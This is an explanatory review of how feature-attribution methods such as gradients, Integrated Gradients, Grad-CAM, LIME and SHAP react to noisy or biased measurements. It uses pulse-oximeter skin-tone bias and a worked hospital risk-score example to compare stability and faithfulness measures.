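# Can explanations of machine learning predictions be trusted when the input data are noisy or biased?

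## How explanations are computed and how measurements go wrong

An explanation method takes a trained machine learning model and one of its inputs, and describes what in the input led to the prediction. People want these explanations because many accurate models, especially deep neural networks, contain too many interacting numbers for anyone to see the reason for a prediction by inspecting them. The explanation is usually an attribution, which gives each feature of the input a number for its contribution. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) give the example of a model that predicts flu. Sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it, and a doctor can compare that list with medical knowledge. For an image, every pixel gets a number, and the resulting heatmap is called a saliency map.

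The features are measurements, and measurements contain errors. A scan can be grainy, a sensor's readings can fluctuate from one second to the next, and a device can read too high for everyone or only for some patients. An explanation method uses only the recorded values, so errors in them can pass into the explanation. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error, how the method computes explanations, and which of several meanings of "trust" a person has in mind.

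Local explanations concern one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, while global explanations describe a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that a global explanation does not change when a single input changes. Errors in a single measurement therefore matter mainly for local explanations. Most of the methods below are post hoc, meaning that they compute an explanation after training, for a model that people cannot interpret directly.

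### The families of explanation methods

Gradient methods measure how much the score for a class would change if one pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear score, where each pixel has a fixed weight and a large weight marks an important pixel. A deep network has no such fixed weights, but near any given image it can be approximated by a linear function whose weights are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. One backward pass through the network computes all of these derivatives, and the saliency map shows their size but not their sign. Raw maps tend to be noisy, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) warns, and this noise need not come from noise in the input.

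Gradients can also give no credit to an input that wholly determines the prediction. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-variable model whose output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the model's only input gets no credit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, as practitioners multiply coefficients by values to inspect a linear model, still gives zero.

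Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, solves the problem with a baseline, a reference input against which the method counts contributions. It travels in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

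In the one-variable model with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. They therefore depend heavily on the baseline. For images, the usual baseline is a black picture, so inputs close to zero never show up on the map because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is close to zero (*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, 2020). A dark region of a scan can strongly affect the score and still appear blank.

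Class activation maps use a deeper layer of the network. A convolutional network, commonly used for images, passes the picture through layers of filters, and each filter produces a feature map, a small grid that marks where its pattern occurs. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map, usually in the last convolutional layer, and averages the gradients within each map to give that map one weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative cells to zero, so that only evidence in favour of the class remains. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, fine-grained gradient pictures looked nearly the same for either animal, while Grad-CAM highlighted the right one. However, its maps are coarse. Two of the networks the paper describes yield a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches over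 the whole picture, so a small lesion could fall within one cell.

Removal-based methods remove a feature and record how the prediction changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 methods into this scheme. Most models need a value for every feature, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value, and *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) sorts the methods partly by the replacement they use. Occlusion replaces part of an image with zeros. LIME, by Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out patches of similar pixels. SHAP averages the prediction over values that the feature takes in a dataset. The replacement serves the same purpose as the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

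LIME generates random variants of the input with some features switched off, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a linear model with few terms to the results, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, and they describe the original model only near that input. Because the variants are random, two runs on the same input can give different coefficients, so some variation in LIME explanations comes from sampling rather than measurement. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (Di Martino and Delmastro, 2022) lists instability among the method's weaknesses.

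*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the average prediction, the best guess when no features are known, and reveals the features one at a time. Each feature is credited with the resulting change in the expected prediction. Since this credit can depend on the order in which features are revealed, SHAP averages it over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee show that, among methods that split a prediction into a sum, only SHAP has all three of these properties: the contributions add up to the prediction, an absent feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls when the model changes to rely on it more.

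Well-founded rules can still disagree on clean data. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of two numbers. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. The researchers call a preference between the two results "somewhat subjective".

Models that are readable by design, such as a linear score, a short decision tree or a list of rules, need no separate explanation method because the calculation is itself the explanation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends this approach to language models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) caution that a claim of readability by design must be verified. Their example is attention, the weights a language network uses to combine information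 from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on whether they reflect the model's reasoning.

### Noise, bias and attack

Metrology, the science of measurement, splits error into two components. Random error varies unpredictably across repeated measurements, and the JCGM, the international committee behind the field's standard vocabulary, notes that its average is generally assumed to be zero. Systematic error, in the JCGM definition, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". In a model's inputs, random error is input noise and systematic error is measurement bias. Averaging many readings reduces the noise, but the US Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error* stresses that it does not reduce the bias.

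Pulse oximeter readings are both noisy and biased. The device clips onto a fingertip and shines red and infrared light through it to estimate oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that carries oxygen. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five oximeter models with arterial blood samples from 903 critically ill adults in England. At the same true saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin. Even small differences can matter because clinicians act on thresholds. When true saturation was 92% or less, the share of readings above 94% was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin, depending on the device. The usual measure of total error showed no consistent pattern across skin tones because random scatter dominated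 it.

Measurement bias can be uniform, shifting every reading in the same way, or site-specific, depending on the equipment. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* compared 34 oximeters and found that performance varied across manufacturers and models, so two hospitals can record different readings for the same blood oxygen level. A machine learning model moved between those hospitals undergoes site shift, a change in its data unrelated to the patients' health.

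The oximeter's error differs by skin tone, and Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) trace this to the light source in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*. The red light spans a band of wavelengths, and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets through dark skin is therefore shifted towards longer wavelengths, which raises the oxygen reading. The device overestimates for darker-skinned patients because manufacturers calibrate it mostly on light-skinned volunteers (about 85%). On this account, calibrating on dark-skinned volunteers would only make it read too low for everyone else.

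Bias also arises when a recorded variable is a proxy for the quantity that matters. Many oximeter studies used ethnicity in place of skin tone, whereas Martin and colleagues measured skin tone directly with a spectrophotometer. Even a correctly recorded ethnicity can misrepresent a particular patient's skin tone.

Unlike ordinary noise, a deliberate attack is a search for a change to the input, often too small to see, that produces an explanation the attacker prefers. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but it does not show how often a fluctuating sensor would produce one by accident. Estimating that requires a noise model, which is an assumption about the size and shape of ordinary errors.

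### Stability, faithfulness and plausibility

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, for example when a patient moves during a scan. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how closely it matches what a human expert would point to. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Subhash and colleagues found the same property called robustness, stability and even fidelity. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls stability "consistency", a word that Lundberg and Lee use for something else.

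An explanation can be stable or plausible without being faithful. A procedure that returned the same heatmap for every chest X-ray would be perfectly stable but would explain nothing. Lago and colleagues tested two class activation methods on synthetic mammograms with lesions in known locations, and the heatmaps from Ablation CAM matched the lesions much better than those from Eigen CAM. This makes the Ablation CAM heatmaps more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. If a network had learned to rely on something other than the lesion, a faithful heatmap would have to highlight that instead.

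Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and wrongly believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. Even if people decide better with explanations than without, the explanations may not be faithful. In another hypothetical case from Jacovi and Goldberg, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and perform better, although none of the highlights reflect the model's reasoning. Medical researchers still distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations, for instance in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026).

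Faithfulness is hard to test. One common test erases the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks that the prediction changes a lot. Another keeps only those features and checks that the prediction barely changes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that accepted criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. Sundararajan and colleagues identified another problem with erasure early on. An image with erased pixels may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model's score may drop for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore sets two conditions for a faithful attribution. The attribution's scores must predict, within a set tolerance, the effect of changing the input, and the model's training must have included changes of that kind.

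### A worked example: lactate and oxygen

A hypothetical hospital risk score adds up weighted readings. Lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen, has a weight of 0.5. Oxygen saturation has a weight of −0.2, because a lower saturation means a higher risk. The average patient has a lactate of 2 and a saturation of 96.

If the features are independent, the Shapley attribution in a linear model has a simple form:

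contribution = weight × (reading − average reading)

*Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives the proof. While a feature is unknown, the expected score contains its weight times its average. Once the feature becomes known, its weight times the actual reading takes that place. The difference is the same whichever other features are already known, so averaging over orders changes nothing. The contributions then explain the distance from the average prediction to this patient's score. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept as the starting point, which is a slip, since the sum only works from the average prediction.)

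A patient arrives with a lactate of 3 and an oxygen saturation of 90. Lactate contributes 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5 and oxygen contributes −0.2 × (90 − 96) = 1.2, so low oxygen is the main reason for the high score. If the oximeter reads 3 points too high, the record shows 93 and oxygen contributes only −0.2 × (93 − 96) = 0.6. This figure is faithful to the model, which added exactly 0.6 for the recorded oxygen, but it is half of what the patient's true saturation would contribute.

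The same error affects other methods differently:

| Method | Lactate | Oxygen, reading 90 | Oxygen, reading 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Gradient times input, or occlusion with zeros | 1.5 | −18.0 | −18.6 |
| SHAP, or Integrated Gradients from the average patient | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

The error does not affect the gradient, which does not depend on the reading and is therefore the same for every patient. The error causes a small relative change in gradient times input, but only because this method compares the patient with someone whose blood carries no oxygen.

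If we now add noise only to the oximeter, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points, the oxygen contribution has a standard deviation of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. Without the bias, that contribution centres on 1.2 and has to fall by 0.7, or 1.75 standard deviations, before lactate overtakes it, which has about a 4% chance of happening. With the bias, it centres on 0.6. Oxygen would still rank first if there were no noise, but its lead over lactate is only a quarter of a standard deviation, so the chance that lactate overtakes it rises to about 40%.

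Repeated readings help much less when there is bias. Averaging four readings halves the standard deviation if their errors are independent. This lowers the chance of a wrong order from 4% to about 0.02% without bias, but only from 40% to about 31% with bias.

The example's 3-point offset is larger than the skin-tone difference that Martin and colleagues measured, though *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models* cites earlier findings of 2 to 4 points. A constant offset is also a simplification, since all five devices in Martin and colleagues' study read too high at low saturations and too low at high ones. The example's noise is modest compared with the pooled estimates that Benner and colleagues use, which have a mean error of 1.16 points and a standard deviation of 4.48 for Black patients, against 0.44 and 3.80 for White patients. With those figures, lactate would take the lead in the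 example about 30% of the time for a Black patient and 21% for a White patient with the same blood values. Part of the spread in measurement error reflects lasting differences between patients and devices, so repeating the measurement would not remove all of it.

Assuming that features are independent is also a simplification, because lactate and oxygen saturation can be correlated in sick patients. When they are, the original form of SHAP also uses the oxygen reading to estimate the expected lactate, so a faulty oximeter can distort the attribution for a lactate value that the laboratory measured correctly.

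A constant bias cancels out of the attribution when it shifts the patient's reading and the training average by the same amount. Suppose the oximeter also read 3 points too high for everyone in the training data. The average becomes 99, training changes only the intercept, and the patient's contribution is −0.2 × (93 − 99) = 1.2, the same as with an accurate device. The bias does not cancel when a model trained on accurate readings is used at a hospital whose oximeters read 3 points too high. The stored average is still 96, so the oxygen contribution is 0.6 too low for every patient there.

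An offset that affects only one group does not cancel either. Suppose the device reads 3 points too high for a tenth of the patients and the weight stays at −0.2, although biased training data can change the weight too. The overall average rises to 96.3. A patient from the affected group with a true saturation of 90 gets −0.2 × (93 − 96.3) = 0.66 for oxygen. A patient outside the group with the same saturation gets −0.2 × (90 − 96.3) = 1.26, slightly more than the correct 1.2, even though the device measured that patient accurately. The gap of 0.6 is the size of the weight times the offset, so it doesn't depend on how large the group is. Using a separate average for each group would give both patients 1.2, provided the groups have the same true average, but the affected patient's risk score would still be 0.6 too low.

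## The view that an explanation must be stable before it can be trusted

Many researchers make stability a condition of trusting an explanation. Suppose a patient's oximeter reads 90 one minute and 92 the next, although the patient's condition has not changed. If the risk score barely changes but the main reason given for it switches from low oxygen to high lactate, the doctor cannot tell which reason to act on.

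### Reasons to demand stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, gave two arguments for requiring stability. First, people read a local explanation as a description of how the model behaves near an input, and that description is valid only if it stays roughly the same for all nearby inputs. Second, people use the simple explanation in place of the complicated model to make predictions, which works only if the explanation still holds when the input changes a little. For example, a doctor who learns that low oxygen raised the risk score will expect a slightly lower reading to raise it further.

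Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, connect stability to faithfulness mathematically. They use the explanation φ to predict how much the output of the model F will change when the input x changes by an amount I, and they average the squared error over many such changes:

infidelity = average of [I · φ(x) − (F(x) − F(x − I))]²

They show that if the explanation is much more sensitive to the input than the model is, infidelity must be large somewhere nearby. Roughly, if the model responds in almost the same way at two neighbouring inputs, two very different explanations cannot both predict its responses well. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) goes further, arguing that robust explanations should generally help people find faithful ones, but concedes that the result can depend on how one measures faithfulness.

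The philosophical argument for robustness depends on what the explanation is for. In *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, Hancox-Li (2020) accepts that someone checking a model's arithmetic may not care about robustness. But a rejected loan applicant will probably take the explanation as a justification, and people expect justifications to rest on real patterns in the world, such as that people who repaid past loans tend to repay new ones. Scientists have long treated robustness as evidence of a real pattern, because a result that survives small changes in the data and assumptions is less likely to be an accident of any one of them.

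Hancox-Li worries about unstable local explanations for three reasons. First, instruments have finite precision, so an explanation that changes within the margin of error depends on measurement error. Second, we expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, and when LIME explains two such inputs differently, nobody can look inside the black box to see which explanation is right. Third, outside chaotic systems, similar events usually have similar explanations. *ExSum* (2022), a work on how people use local explanations to understand a whole model, adds that general patterns are easier to spot when explanations vary slowly.

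Hancox-Li also wants different methods, and different models of similar accuracy, to lead to the same explanation, but they often don't. Jiayun Dong and Cynthia Rudin studied models fitted to the data behind COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that relied more on race relied less on criminal history. An organisation could therefore pick whichever model makes race look unimportant, which Hancox-Li calls a moral hazard.

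Agreement between methods is good evidence when their errors are independent. If two such methods are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong only 4% of the time. But explanation methods applied to the same patient all start from the same recorded values, so their agreement is no evidence that the oximeter was working properly.

### Measuring stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, the largest ratio of change in explanation to change in input within a small neighbourhood:

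L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

The double bars stand for straight-line distance, and a low value means a stable explanation. Categorical features do not allow tiny changes, so for these the researchers compare each case with similar real cases from the test data.

The estimate is easy to compute for the linear risk score with weights of 0.5 for lactate and −0.2 for oxygen. If lactate changes by a and oxygen by b, their SHAP contributions change by 0.5a and −0.2b, so the ratio is

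√(0.25a² + 0.04b²) / √(a² + b²)

The ratio is largest when only lactate changes. The local Lipschitz estimate is therefore 0.5, the largest absolute weight, for every patient and every size of neighbourhood. If only oxygen changes, the ratio is 0.2, so the 3-point oximeter error shifted the oxygen contribution by 0.6. The estimate bounds how far a bias of known size can shift the explanation, but it does not show whether a bias exists, because it is 0.5 around both the recorded saturation of 93 and the true saturation of 90.

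The estimate also depends on units. If the hospital recorded lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, the readings would be about nine times larger and lactate's weight would shrink to about 0.056. The estimate would fall to 0.2, although the model, the patients and the contributions would be the same. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore name no ideal value. They use the estimate to compare methods and let the acceptable level depend on the application. In the worked example, one could base a limit on the decision at stake. Lactate overtakes oxygen as the main reason once the oximeter reads 3.5 points too high, so the ranking is reliable only if oximeter errors stay well below that.

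Some explanations have no finite Lipschitz estimate. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list Lipschitz stability among the formal properties that researchers want from attribution methods, and note that raw gradients lack it in practice. In the one-variable model whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient is 1 just below x = 1 and 0 just above. Between x = 0.999 and x = 1.001 the gradient changes by 1 over a distance of 0.002, a ratio of 500, and the ratio grows without limit as the two inputs get closer to 1. Many neural networks consist of units with kinks like this one. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 avoids the jump here, because its attribution equals the model's output, which never changes faster than the input. Yeh and colleagues avoid infinite values by not dividing by distance. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change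 in the explanation within a chosen radius, which is 1 for the gradient in this example.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object instead that the local Lipschitz estimate assumes a model behaves alike on similar inputs. But a network can reach the same class through different internal computations, and then the explanation should change. They propose three measures of relative stability. Each is based on the proportional change in the explanation and takes the largest ratio found among input changes that leave the predicted class the same. Despite the name, a higher value means less stability.

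| Measure | Divides by | What it corrects |
|---|---|---|
| Relative input stability | Proportional change in the input | Lets one compare methods whose attributions differ in scale |
| Relative representation stability | Proportional change in the network's internal representation | Allows for a model that reaches the same class by a different internal route |
| Relative output stability | Change in the model's raw score | Allows for a change in the model's behaviour when its internals are inaccessible |

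In the worked example, an oximeter reading of 93 instead of 90 changes the input by 3.3% and halves the oxygen contribution from 1.2 to 0.6, a ratio of 15. A 10% rise in lactate, from 3 to 3.3, raises its contribution by 30%, a ratio of 3. Relative input stability is therefore 15, the larger of the two ratios, whatever units the hospital uses for lactate. Oxygen, instead of lactate, is now the less stable part of the explanation.

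Dividing by small numbers creates new problems, though. For a patient with a saturation of 95, close to the average of 96, the oxygen ratio is 95, although oxygen contributes only 0.2 to the score. Relative output stability can even penalise explanations that are exactly right. If lactate rises from 3 to 3.4 and saturation from 90 to 91, lactate's contribution rises from 0.5 to 0.7 and saturation's falls from 1.2 to 1.0, so the score does not change. The measure then divides by a tiny constant used in place of zero and gives an enormous value.

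Agarwal and colleagues tested six explanation methods, plus random attributions as a control, on data about credit, bail and income. They took 100 test cases from each dataset and made 50 slightly altered copies of each. No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best on the representation and output measures, by an average of 12.7%.

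### Random noise, worst-case search and repeated runs

The 2018 experiments that made instability a prominent concern mixed two kinds of test. In one, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola made three copies of an image of a handwritten digit and added random Gaussian noise to each. The network's predicted probability barely changed, but the explanations varied considerably, most of all those from LIME and occlusion. Random noise can therefore alter an explanation while barely changing the prediction, but three copies of one digit are too few to show how often this happens. Some of LIME's variation may also have come from its own random sampling.

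The other test used optimisation to search near an input for the change with the largest Lipschitz ratio. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an altered version that looks almost identical. The probability of the predicted class fell only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency map changed greatly.

Like a deliberate attack, worst-case search shows how much an explanation can change, not how much it usually does, and for images the two can differ greatly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the size used in the experiment, contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a saliency map reacts to only one pattern of change across those numbers. A search can put the whole change into that pattern. Random noise of the same total size spreads over every possible pattern, and typically only about 1/388 of its size (one over the square root of 150,528) falls into that one. A large change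 in the worst case may therefore reveal little about how ordinary noise affects the explanation of a grainy scan. A search that finds only small changes does not prove much either, because the program allowed only 200 tries per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, and could have missed a larger change.

The measures in the literature reflect both purposes. Subhash and colleagues found that some measures use the largest change in the explanation, some the average change, and some the largest ratio.

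For a fluctuating sensor, the average is more informative than the maximum because it reflects the readings a doctor sees. The maximum is better suited to studying deliberate attacks. Neither the average nor the maximum describes a bias. In the worked example, the noise affects only the oximeter, so the relevant ratio is 0.2, not the worst-case 0.5.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measure how much random sampling changes the attributions from methods such as LIME. They run a method 50 times on the same input and record the spread of each feature's attribution. The separability of two features is 0 if their spreads coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. The method is k-stable if its top k features are all separated by at least a chosen threshold, so k shows how far down the ranking the order is reliable. SHAP was generally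 more stable than LIME on the four datasets they tested. But separability does not reflect measurement error. The SHAP values in the worked example involve no sampling, so their separability is 1 even when the oximeter reads 3 points too high.

### Stable explanations that carry no information

The main objection to relying on stability is that a constant explanation, like the heatmap that is the same for every chest X-ray, is perfectly stable whether or not it describes the model. Yeh and colleagues point out that such an explanation has the lowest possible max-sensitivity. A program that returned 1 for oxygen and 0 for lactate for every patient would have a local Lipschitz estimate of 0, better than SHAP's 0.5. The gradient of the risk score is also the same for every patient, so it gets 0 too, but it describes the model correctly. Infidelity distinguishes the two, because the gradient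 predicts every change in the risk score exactly and the arbitrary constant does not.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tests whether explanations depend on the model. Replacing a network's weights with random numbers destroys what it has learned, so a faithful explanation should change. The researchers randomised the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, and in a separate experiment one layer at a time. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two guided methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in a picture without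 using any model.

The outline of a bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which still showed a bird. However, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, which someone judging the maps by eye could easily have missed.

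A stability score can fail to detect that a model's weights have been randomised. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), max-sensitivity, which measures stability, stayed almost unchanged as the weights were randomised, while infidelity rose significantly from the second or third randomised layer onwards.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, criticize the weight-randomization test because a handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a trained and a random network may both properly highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image combined two pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted that picture for the trained network and both pictures for the random one, so it passed, as plain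 gradients did. Guided Backpropagation's earlier failure may therefore reflect the choice of images, and passing the test may be too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between methods.

Defenders of stability can accept all this, because they need only claim that stability is necessary, not sufficient. Schuster and Boge (2025) take this position in *How can we trust opaque systems?* and add a requirement that rules out constant explanations. Their criterion of explanation method robustness requires a method to give similar explanations for similar cases or models and different explanations for clearly different ones. Applied too literally, the criterion would also reject the gradient of the linear risk score, which is correctly the same for every patient. The gradient does pass when one compares models, since changing the weights changes the gradient.

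Once each method has met that criterion, Schuster and Boge ask for explanatory robustness, meaning that different methods with the same goal agree about the same case. They put robustness second because methods can agree and all be wrong. They regard an explanation that fails either criterion as unreliable, but they leave open how strongly passing both correlates with being correct. Measuring that correlation would require experiments in which researchers already know the correct explanation.

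## The view that a changed explanation may be a correct report

Agarwal and colleagues object to the local Lipschitz estimate on the grounds that an explanation should change when the model uses different evidence. Their objection applies to stability tests in general, because a test that penalizes every change will sometimes penalize an accurate explanation. Some researchers therefore want to know why an explanation changed before they count the change against the method that produced it.

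Ju and colleagues (2021) make this argument about language models in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*. Stability tests usually require only that the model gives both inputs the same label, and Ju and colleagues consider a matching label weak evidence of similar reasoning. With two possible labels, even a model guessing at random would give two inputs the same label half the time.

To show that the evidence a model uses does change, the researchers needed a model whose evidence they could see without an explanation method. The first part of their model selects about a fifth of the words in a film review, and the second part uses only those words to classify the review as positive or negative. The researchers then searched for synonyms that would keep the label the same but change the selected words as much as possible. With 10% of the words replaced, they found a version of the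 review that had no selected words in common with the original in 31.8% of cases, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With 20% replaced, the figure was 50.5%. An explanation that stayed the same in those cases would have been wrong. Because the search looked for the worst case, these figures don't show how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

### Two sources of change

An explanation can change because the model behaves differently at the new input or because of how the explanation method turns that behaviour into numbers. When LIME gives two different explanations for the same input, the difference must come from the method. When the input also changes, the two causes are harder to separate.

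Suppose the hospital risk score no longer adds up its two readings but uses whichever is more worrying:

risk = the larger of 0.5 × (lactate − 2) and 0.2 × (96 − oxygen)

A patient's lactate of 4.2 gives 1.1. If the oximeter reads 90, oxygen gives 1.2 and determines the score. If it reads 91, oxygen gives 1.0, so lactate determines the score, which falls to 1.1.

| Method | Lactate, reading 90 | Oxygen, reading 90 | Lactate, reading 91 | Oxygen, reading 91 |
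|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from the average patient | 0 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Shapley values from the average patient | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The gradient and Integrated Gradients switch completely from oxygen to lactate, which is correct because at a reading of 91 a slightly different oxygen level would not affect the score. The Shapley values change much less because they also include what each reading would have contributed without the other. Both explanations are accurate, but they measure different things. If the true saturation is 90 and the oximeter's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example, about 40% of readings fall above the switching point of 90.5.

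Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, separate two sources of change mathematically. Their method follows a path from a baseline to the input, as Integrated Gradients does, and at each step it divides the change in the model's output among the pixels, using weights based on the gradient. When the input changes slightly, the attribution changes by approximately the sum, along the path, of

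weight × change in the output step + change in weight × output step

Myana and colleagues call the first term the model response and regard its bound as the change a faithful method should reflect. The second term, the weight variation, shifts credit among the pixels when the gradients change.

But the second term also carries information. If we split the Integrated Gradients result in the same way, the model response is the 0.1 fall in the score, and the weight variation is the transfer of more than a full point from oxygen to lactate. From that transfer, the doctor can see which reading determined the score. Myana and colleagues accept that weight variation can be informative, and their method has a setting that controls how much of it to keep. At one extreme, every pixel gets the same credit, which is stable but useless. With a moderate setting, their method was on average about 47 times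 as stable as the next-best method on image networks, and its scores on common faithfulness tests were about the same (0.44% better on average). This suggests that much of the instability in older methods was unnecessary, although those tests depend only on the order in which a method ranks the pixels.

### Why gradients jump

Many image networks consist largely of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. A network with one layer of these units computes

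F(x) = Σ vₖ × max(0, wₖ · x + bₖ)

where wₖ and bₖ determine when unit k is on and vₖ is the weight of its output. The gradient is the sum of vₖwₖ over the units that are on. It therefore stays constant throughout any region where the same units are on, a property that *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes for piecewise linear functions in general. At the border where unit k switches on or off, the gradient jumps by vₖwₖ, however small the step across the border. The output does not jump, because the unit's own output is close to zero on both sides. A gradient map can therefore change abruptly while the prediction barely moves.

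Deep ReLU networks have the same structure, with many more regions. *On variation of gradients of deep neural networks* (2018) finds that the gradient jumps most where a unit in the network's narrowest layer switches on or off. The modified risk score contains one ReLU unit, since the larger of a and b equals b + max(0, a − b). Many newer networks use smooth units, whose gradients can change quickly but do not jump.

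Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed these fluctuations in a real network. They added a little random noise to a photograph and examined images along the straight line from the original to the noisy copy. The original and the copy looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image along the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the whole image. The noise was random, not chosen to change the derivatives as much as possible, but the example covers only one pixel in one photograph.

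Smilkov and colleagues suspected that such fluctuations are essentially meaningless, but allowed that the scattered pixels in a noisy map might be central to the network's decision. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) lists both possibilities among the competing hypotheses. The mathematics supports each of them in part. A gradient exactly describes the model's response to an infinitely small change in the input. But a doctor needs to know how the model responds to changes as large as a sensor's error. Such changes may cross many borders between regions, and the gradient from a single region can be a poor guide to their effect.

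### Which inputs count as similar

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, want stability tests to reveal weaknesses in the explanation method rather than in the network. They argue that two images that look alike to a person may not be alike to the network. In their definition, an image x′ is similar to x only if it is close in its pixel values and also in its logit, the raw score F that the network gives the predicted class:

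|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

Their metric, output similarity-based robustness, is the average distance between the explanation of the original image and those of similar images. A lower value means a more stable explanation.

To find similar images, they use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. They train a separate pair of networks for each test image on about 1,500 copies of that image, adding terms to the training objective for the predicted class and its logit.

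The researchers tested about eight explanation methods on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, training one accurate and one inaccurate network for each dataset (94.5% and 76.5% accurate on the X-rays). The new metric ranked the explanation methods in the same order for both networks, but an older sensitivity measure did not. On the photographs, for example, the older measure ranked Integrated Gradients last for the accurate network but fourth for the inaccurate one. One would expect this if the older measure partly reflects the network's quality.

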